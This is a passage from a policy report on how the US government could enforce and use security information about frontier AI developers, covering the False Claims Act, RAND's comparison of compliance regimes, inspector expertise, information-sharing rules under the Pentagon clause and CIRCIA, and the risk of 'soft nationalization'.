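The government's main legal tool against contractors that lie about their security is the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money may have to pay up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee who knows about the lie can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. The $13 million settlement with two aerospace companies, described earlier, resolved claims under this law. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* reports a steady run of settlements during 2025 with companies that had accepted security terms without doing the work to understand and meet them. The law firm expects the AI security rules that Congress has ordered to become a major source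 of such cases too.

A $13 million settlement would cost a frontier developer less than three days of chip time on the 100,000-chip cluster. But damages depend on the sum at stake, so a developer that took a $300 million security package and signed false statements to keep it could in theory owe up to $900 million. The threat of a lawsuit by an employee may matter more, since former employees of frontier developers have publicly criticised their companies' security.

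The act could also solve part of the bargaining problem described earlier. Officials cannot credibly threaten to leave a developer's weights unprotected because it missed a report, but they could threaten to sue it for signing a false one while still protecting the weights. For this to work, the funding agreement would have to require the developer to certify each report and make payment depend on the certificates. Officials would also have to enforce the terms, because the Supreme Court said in 2016 that if the government keeps paying a company it knows has broken a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not important enough to support a claim.

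The act would do little when the government's help is not money, because a company that misled officials to get a fast permit or a classified briefing would be harder to sue under it. It also punishes false statements, not weak security, so a developer that admitted its failings would not be liable under it.

### What RAND found in other industries

Mitch and colleagues compared the rules that protect sensitive data and facilities in several American industries to see what makes companies comply. They say they studied seven sets of rules, though an overview in their report lists eight. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and the security profession between January and March 2025. Few of the interviewees worked at AI companies at the time, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk so soon after a change of administration.

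The researchers had too little public information on breaches and defences to say which rules produced the best security. Their evidence mostly covers whether organisations followed the rules and what went wrong when officials tried to check.

| Rules | Who checks, and how | Difficulties or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects plants, using their reports to decide where to look hardest | A plant cannot operate without its licence, so it cannot opt out |
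| Chemical plants | CISA reviewed each site's security plan and inspected it | Guidance on computer security went more than a decade without an update; the legal authority lapsed in 2023 |
| Health records | The health department relies on complaints, breach reports and some audits | More than a million organisations to cover; the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point |
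| Electricity grid | An industry body sets standards with federal backing | Some companies ignored the standards until a 2005 law allowed penalties |
| Payment cards | An industry council requires automated scans and tests | Some approved scanners missed known flaws, so insecure companies passed |
| Cloud services for government | Outside assessors and continuous monitoring | Approvals were slow, and some agencies used unapproved services |
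| Classified defence work | DCSA reviews cleared contractors | A company that doesn't need the work can leave |
| Pentagon reporting clause | Originally the contractors themselves | The 2019 audit found required protections missing |

Health care gives the clearest evidence on inspection. In the early years the health department mostly relied on organisations to assess themselves and audited them only after a complaint or a breach. When it began auditing a sample on its own initiative, it found widespread failures, including many organisations that lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Mitch and colleagues conclude that companies are less likely to comply fully without independent checks, and the Pentagon's experience supports this.

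Breach reports and inspections also work better together. The nuclear regulator sends more inspectors to plants that report repeated or serious events, and the health department investigates organisations that report breaches. A government that funded AI security could likewise use breach reports to decide where to inspect, for example by visiting a training cluster after a single badly explained breach.

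Inspectors in these industries seldom punish anyone. They usually agree a plan and a deadline for repairs, and keep fines for serious, repeated or deliberate failures. Many act partly as advisers, which may encourage candour but also means they come to know the company's security team quite well and may be slow to suspect it of hiding something.

Mitch and colleagues recommend no single scheme for AI. They argue that the choice should depend on how dangerous policymakers think frontier models could become and how much they trust the market. If the danger is catastrophic, they think a law with strict standards may be justified. The version they outline would require developers to register their training runs through a secure website and give the estimated number of operations, the type of model and the source of the computing power. Inspectors could interview developers and walk through the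 training process. The quarterly "risk" reports would mainly cover lesser intrusions and how fast the company detected them, so officials would learn more about model development from the registration form.

### A handful of very large companies

Most of the shortages in RAND's cases come from numbers, and frontier AI has very small ones. Suppose six assessors spent two weeks at each of five developers every quarter. They would need

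5 developers × 4 visits × 6 people × 2 weeks = 240 person-weeks a year,

or about five full-time staff, plus time to prepare and write reports. The government could inspect every frontier developer more often than most defence contractors would ever see an assessor under CMMC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at each power plant, and doing the same at five AI companies would be affordable.

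Small firms' complaints about flexible rules would also matter less. RAND's researchers heard that these rules burden organisations without a security department, because they have to assess their own risks and justify their own defences. A frontier developer can do both, so officials could set it a goal, such as keeping a foreign intelligence service away from its weights, and examine how well its defences meet that goal.

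The incentives that keep defence contractors and nuclear plants compliant transfer poorly to frontier AI developers. A machine shop that loses its Pentagon work may close, and a nuclear plant that loses its licence must shut down, but a frontier developer can turn down a security grant and carry on. Mitch and colleagues similarly argue that companies doing classified work stay in the scheme only while the contracts are worth the trouble. In their version of the scheme for developers that sell to the government, officials could suspend a developer's authorisation, but this would also hurt the agencies using its models, which would have few other suppliers.

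Larger fines would need a law. In RAND's illustration, a critical violation brings a $10 million fine, plus $5 million a day until the company fixes the problem. Total fines are capped at a percentage of annual revenue, such as 2 percent. The daily fine is about what the 100,000-chip cluster costs to run, so it would roughly double the cost of training. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days. That would hurt more than losing a grant, but the developer could still finish a 90-day training run and owe no more than the cap.

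Publicity puts more pressure on well-known companies, but it is harder to use carefully. The regulator in RAND's outline would publish an annual account of security failures without naming the companies. With five developers, readers could probably guess who was responsible, especially if only one had recently suffered a breach. Companies might then report less, or press the regulator to publish too little to be informative.

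A refusal would also cost officials more here than among 200,000 contractors, because it could hide the most advanced model of all.

### Who could read the evidence

Inspectors who understand model training would be harder to find than inspectors in general. According to GAO, a lead CMMC assessor needs five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit, along with a recognised qualification. Some may also know about machine learning, but the rules do not require it. The Pentagon's assessment centre, which would inspect companies at Level 3, also has to check the private firms that want to become assessors, and 14 firms were waiting to be checked in December 2025.

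Mitch and colleagues warn that the government may lack the technical expertise to write security requirements for AI and keep them up to date. Interpreting a training run takes a different kind of knowledge. Suppose an assessor sees in the logs that the developer's checkpoints shrank from 4 terabytes to 1 terabyte on day 40. There are at least three possible reasons:

- The company stopped saving the bookkeeping data it needs to resume the run, and the model is the same size as before.
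- It began storing each weight with fewer bits to save space.
- It started training a smaller model on the answers of the large one, to get something nearly as capable that is cheaper to run.

The first two would not interest most officials. The third would mean that a second model existed and that a thief could steal it four times as fast. A security assessor would probably note that the files were still encrypted and move on. A machine-learning specialist would check the configuration file or ask an engineer, and have the answer in a few minutes.

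One of the CAISI employees who test frontier models could accompany the security assessors. The visits in the example above would take one specialist 40 weeks a year, so two or three people could cover them comfortably. But CAISI is short of staff for its existing duties, and the government would be competing for these specialists with the companies they inspect. Officials could borrow specialists from organisations such as METR, but these organisations also work with the developers, and the specialists would need security clearances to join an inspection of a classified site.

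Even specialists would need more than a short visit. METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, even though they didn't have to check physical security. A government team with only one AI expert and all 134 requirements of CMMC Level 3 to test would have to decide before it arrived what it wanted to know about the training run.

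## Whether governments could use security information for other purposes

If an inspector works out that a developer is training a second model, the people guarding the site need to know, because that model could also be stolen. Officials writing AI policy would like to know too, and a prosecutor might. Whom the inspector may tell depends on the rule under which the inspector found out. American rules range from almost no restriction on how the information is used to a short list of permitted uses.

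### The Pentagon clause

The Pentagon's breach clause, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), requires the government to guard what it calls contractor attributional/proprietary information against unauthorised use or release. This covers trade secrets, commercially sensitive facts that a company does not usually share, and anything that would identify the company, such as the location of a site. Almost everything officials could learn about a training run would fit this definition. When officials lawfully release such information, they must try to include only what the purpose requires.

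The permitted releases are broad. The Pentagon may pass on material that the company did not create for it, such as images of the company's servers, in five cases:

- to entities whose missions the information may affect
- to entities that may help diagnose, detect or mitigate cyber incidents
- to government bodies that conduct counterintelligence or law enforcement investigations
- for national security purposes, including awareness of cyber threats and defence against them
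- to firms that the government has hired to support this work

Information created by or for the Pentagon may be used more widely, for "any other lawful Government purpose or activity", subject to other laws. The clause puts the breach report in this category even though the company writes it. A company's own account of a breach therefore has less protection than the material on its servers, which is a good reason to keep the account short. It is unclear whether a Pentagon analyst's notes on the servers also fall in this category. The notes derive from the company's material, but a government lawyer could argue that the Pentagon created them.

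The clause does not define national security purposes, and the word "including" suggests that cyber defence is only one example. Assessing whether a new model could help an enemy build weapons is a national security purpose in any ordinary sense, although a company could reasonably argue that the whole clause is about breaches and that officials should read the phrase in that light. The first three cases also describe who may receive the information but not what the recipient may do with it.

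These limits apply only to releases outside the Pentagon. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so releases to it do not need to fit any of the five cases. The clause also forbids unauthorised use inside the department, but does not list the authorised uses.

Support contractors who handle reported information face tighter rules than officials do. *Subpart 204.73* restricts how they may use it, and a company can sue them for misusing its information. The subpart also tells contracting officers that a breach is not, by itself, evidence of poor security, but they must weigh it in an overall assessment of whether the company met the terms of its contract. A report can therefore count against the company that filed it.

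### Companies with clearances

Congress has changed its rule for contractors that hold clearances. The defence act for 2013 prohibited the Pentagon from sharing a cleared contractor's own information outside the department without the contractor's approval. In November 2015 Congress replaced the approval requirement with a list much like the first four cases above, according to the amendment notes in U.S. Code's *Reporting on penetrations of networks and information systems of certain contractors* (2023). It kept the limit on forensic access described earlier, under which analysts may look only for stolen Pentagon information. Analysts therefore see less of a cleared company's systems, but the Pentagon can fairly freely share what they see.

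A stricter rule has protected contractors to the intelligence agencies since 2014. The U.S. Code's *Reports to the intelligence community on penetrations of networks and information systems* bars the agencies from passing a contractor's own information outside the intelligence community without the contractor's approval. It makes exceptions for oversight by certain committees of Congress and for law enforcement agencies investigating the reported break-in. A developer cleared as an intelligence contractor could stop the CIA from sending a model's test scores to the Commerce Department.

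The protection has gaps. The agencies, including the NSA, can share the information among themselves. Congress also told the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to let a company with both kinds of clearance file a single report. If the Pentagon held a copy, it could presumably share it under its own looser rule.

### CIRCIA

CIRCIA works the other way round, by listing what officials may do. Under U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, federal agencies may use the information that companies report to CISA "solely for" these purposes:

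- cybersecurity
- identifying a cyber threat, its source or a security vulnerability
- responding to or preventing a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, including terrorism and weapons of mass destruction
- responding to a serious threat to a child
- preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes that arise from the reported incident, and certain other offences

Planning AI policy is not on the list, and neither is checking whether a developer tests its models properly.

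Federal, state and local governments also may not regulate a company using information they obtained solely from its report to CISA. The ban extends to enforcement, so New York's financial regulator could not fine a developer based solely on what the developer reported under CIRCIA. Reports may still inform new cybersecurity rules, and the ban does not apply to a regulator that expressly lets companies meet its own reporting duty by reporting to CISA. Companies have been asking for such arrangements to avoid filing the same facts twice, but they might lose the protection as a result.

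The public cannot obtain the reports through federal or state freedom-of-information laws. Filing a report does not waive legal privilege, so a company that gives CISA a summary of its lawyers' findings can still withhold those findings from people who are suing it. Nobody can sue a company just for filing a report. Courts and regulators cannot receive the report in evidence, or any document created solely to prepare it. They can still demand the server logs used to write it, since the company would have kept those anyway.

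A company that ignores CISA's questions loses much of this protection. CISA can then subpoena the information and pass it to prosecutors and regulators, who may use it in enforcement.

Once CIRCIA takes effect, any federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident will have to send it to CISA within 24 hours. CISA must respect any stricter protections that came with the report. But CIRCIA's ban on regulatory use covers only information that a government got solely through direct reporting to CISA, so it probably would not cover the Pentagon's copy of the same report. A funding condition that required developers to report breaches to the Pentagon would therefore leave them more exposed to regulatory use of their reports than one that required them to report to CISA.

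Until the final rule appears, companies report to CISA voluntarily and can ask for protection under a separate programme for infrastructure information, as Infosecurity Magazine notes. Title 6 of the U.S. Code allows a state that receives such information to use it only to protect infrastructure or to investigate or prosecute a crime, and the state needs the company's written consent to pass it on.

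### What inspectors see

The rules on inspections focus on keeping findings confidential. When Pentagon staff carry out the most demanding assessments of the 110 requirements, the standard clause has limited the detailed documentation to internal Pentagon use. That would keep a developer's network diagrams from the Commerce Department but not from the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. DCSA's inspectors also work for the Pentagon, so the department already has whatever they learn at a cleared site.

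The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, but it does little to control how officials use what they know in their own work. An assessor who noticed 4-terabyte checkpoints in an access log could mention them to a Pentagon colleague who worked on AI policy without breaking any obvious rule.

Inspection findings are already used outside security as evidence in false claims cases, but those cases concern whether a company told the truth about its defences, not what it was developing.

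A funding agreement could settle the question for AI in a sentence or two by listing who may see inspection findings and for what purposes. Without such a list, developers would rely mainly on the inspecting department's discretion.

### A dangerous capability in the logs

Suppose that after the checkpoint theft described earlier, the Pentagon asks for images of the affected servers. While looking for traces of the intruder, two forensic analysts open a log of the company's weekly tests. Until then, nobody outside the company knew that on day 50 the unreleased model had taken over the control system of a simulated water plant in 14 of 20 attempts. The company's best public model had succeeded in 1 of 20.

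Under the Pentagon clause, the analysts could tell the NSA immediately and CAISI on national security grounds. They could also warn water utilities, whose missions the information affects, though they should try to leave out the developer's name. If the company had a Pentagon clearance, the analysts should not have been reading test logs, which have nothing to do with stolen Pentagon information. But that limit applies to what they may ask to see, and the rule on sharing would still allow them to pass the result on.

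CISA does not collect server images under CIRCIA, so it would have the result only if the company included it in a report, perhaps to explain why the theft was serious. CISA could then warn the utilities without naming the company and bring in CAISI to work out what the thief could do with the model. No agency could use the result to argue that the developer should delay releasing the model.

The table shows who could learn about the test result. The answers are interpretations of the rules, and those in the last column are the least certain.

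| Recipient | Pentagon clause, from images | Intelligence contractor rule | CIRCIA report | Pentagon assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Yes | Yes | To counter the threat | Yes |
| CAISI | Yes, for national security | With the company's approval | To counter the threat | Probably not |
| Super Intelligence Force | Yes, for national security | Its chair, as intelligence director | To counter the threat | Probably not |
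| Justice Department | Yes | To investigate the break-in | To investigate the break-in | If it points to fraud |
| Federal Trade Commission | Arguably | With the company's approval | Not to regulate the company | Probably not |
| Water utilities | Yes | With the company's approval | Yes, without naming the company | Probably not |

These rules all permit the analysts to tell CAISI, but none requires it. Two people hired to trace an intruder might not realise that the result mattered, so it could easily stay in a forensic file.

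CIRCIA's limits would also be hard to enforce. Once an official had read the report, another agency might use its own powers to ask the developer for its hacking test results. The agency would then not have obtained the information solely from the report. Using the report as a tip should still fall outside the list of permitted purposes, but the developer would have trouble proving that the agency had done so.

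### Who would want to know

The Super Intelligence Force has the most obvious interest. Its chair, Jay Clayton, has to develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, and information about a measured ability to attack water plants would be directly useful for those plans. The Force will also consult infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton is also the Director of National Intelligence, so he could learn of the result through the intelligence agencies. The stricter contractor rule might not let him share it with members of the Force from other departments.

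The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November 2026. Two senior officials, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, lead it and report to the attorney general, Todd Blanche (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). According to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend enforcement priorities and act as the main contact with Clayton's Force. Its members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division.

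The task force exists partly to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, so it would presumably help to catch whoever stole the checkpoint. But its remit also includes companies that commit fraud, and it coordinates both civil and criminal cases. Prosecutors investigating a theft could find that the developer had misstated its security to get federal money. Under the Pentagon clause, little would stop them from pursuing that, whereas under CIRCIA they could not put the company's report in evidence.

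The task force also would not necessarily use a worrying test result to press for regulation. It has absorbed an earlier unit that challenges state AI laws, and its duties include advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Its lawyers might prefer that the result not reach a state legislature.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, has less need of security files because it can order companies to answer detailed questions. In 2024 it used that power to ask OpenAI, Anthropic and their large investors about their partnerships. The FTC also sues companies that exaggerate their security. A breach report could help it choose which companies to investigate, so the CIRCIA ban on regulatory use matters more for the FTC than for the NSA.

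An executive order restricts what intelligence agencies can collect and keep about American companies. One exception is consent, which a company would give by signing a funding agreement that lets the NSA access its systems. The scope of that consent would matter a great deal, because the NSA's deputy director has said the agency wants access to all models.

### Soft nationalization

In 2024 some AI governance researchers predicted that Washington would gain control of frontier AI through many separate measures rather than a single takeover of the companies, a process they called soft nationalization. Their list of possible measures starts with ones like the Pentagon's breach clause and outside security audits, then moves on to government staff stationed at the companies, clearances for researchers, approval of large training runs, board seats and part-ownership. Because buying companies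 worth more than a trillion dollars would be impractical, they expected officials to choose the least costly combination that met their security concerns, and to add measures as those concerns grew. They did not recommend this approach.

The prediction has a plausible mechanism. Once inspectors have badges and a company has staff who answer their questions, asking one more question takes little effort. Each measure also has its own security justification, so nobody has to vote on all of them together. Information can build up in the same way. The NSA could combine server images from a breach, chip counts from an inspection and a month of testing before release to learn far more about a model than any one measure was meant to reveal. The Pentagon clause would mostly allow this, while CIRCIA would not.

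Since 2024, President Trump has dropped the mandatory reports on large training runs and accepted a shorter review of new models, and his Pentagon has suspended outside security assessments. But the government has also created the Force and the Justice Department's task force, and companies have signed the White House Accord. None of these seems to have given the government a new legal power over training. Nationalization is also a poor word for the early steps, since banks and power plants have had resident inspectors for decades without the state owning them.

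Among other security regimes, the rules on dangerous germs are the clearest example of protection turning into control of the work itself. From 1997, American laboratories had to register before shipping or receiving the most dangerous germs. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the rules to anyone who possessed or used these germs, with inspections and FBI checks on staff. Within a decade of the original rules, new regulations also required laboratories to get approval before certain experiments, such as making a listed germ resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. This expansion came from a new law passed after an attack, not from inspectors reusing what they saw.

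Security rules for chemical plants did not expand into oversight of the plants' work. When Congress created the security programme for high-risk plants, it barred officials from rejecting a plant's security plan for lacking any particular measure. Some campaigners wanted regulators to be able to make the most dangerous plants switch to safer processes, which would have extended oversight to the work itself. The House passed a bill on those lines in 2009, but the Senate did not, and the programme lapsed in 2023.

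The clearance system for defense contractors offers only limited reassurance that governments won't use AI security information for other purposes. Pentagon inspectors have visited aircraft makers for decades without supervising how the same companies design airliners, but the Pentagon had its own contracts for the aircraft it cared about and little reason to look at the rest. With frontier AI, national security officials are interested in the commercial model itself.

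Congress has also treated the two laws on cleared contractors differently. It removed Pentagon contractors' right to refuse sharing less than three years after granting it, but has left the intelligence contractors' version in place for 12 years. So a limit on use can last, but a company cannot be sure that it will.

The germ rules look like the most likely pattern for AI. A breach or an inspection would reveal something alarming, and Congress or the funding agency would then write a new duty in response. A developer could ask for an agreement that limited the government's use of the information to the purposes listed in CIRCIA unless the developer consented to others. That would bind officials only until the agreement expired. By then the developer might have moved its largest cluster onto federal land, with power plants that the government had helped finance, and would find it hard to refuse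 new terms.
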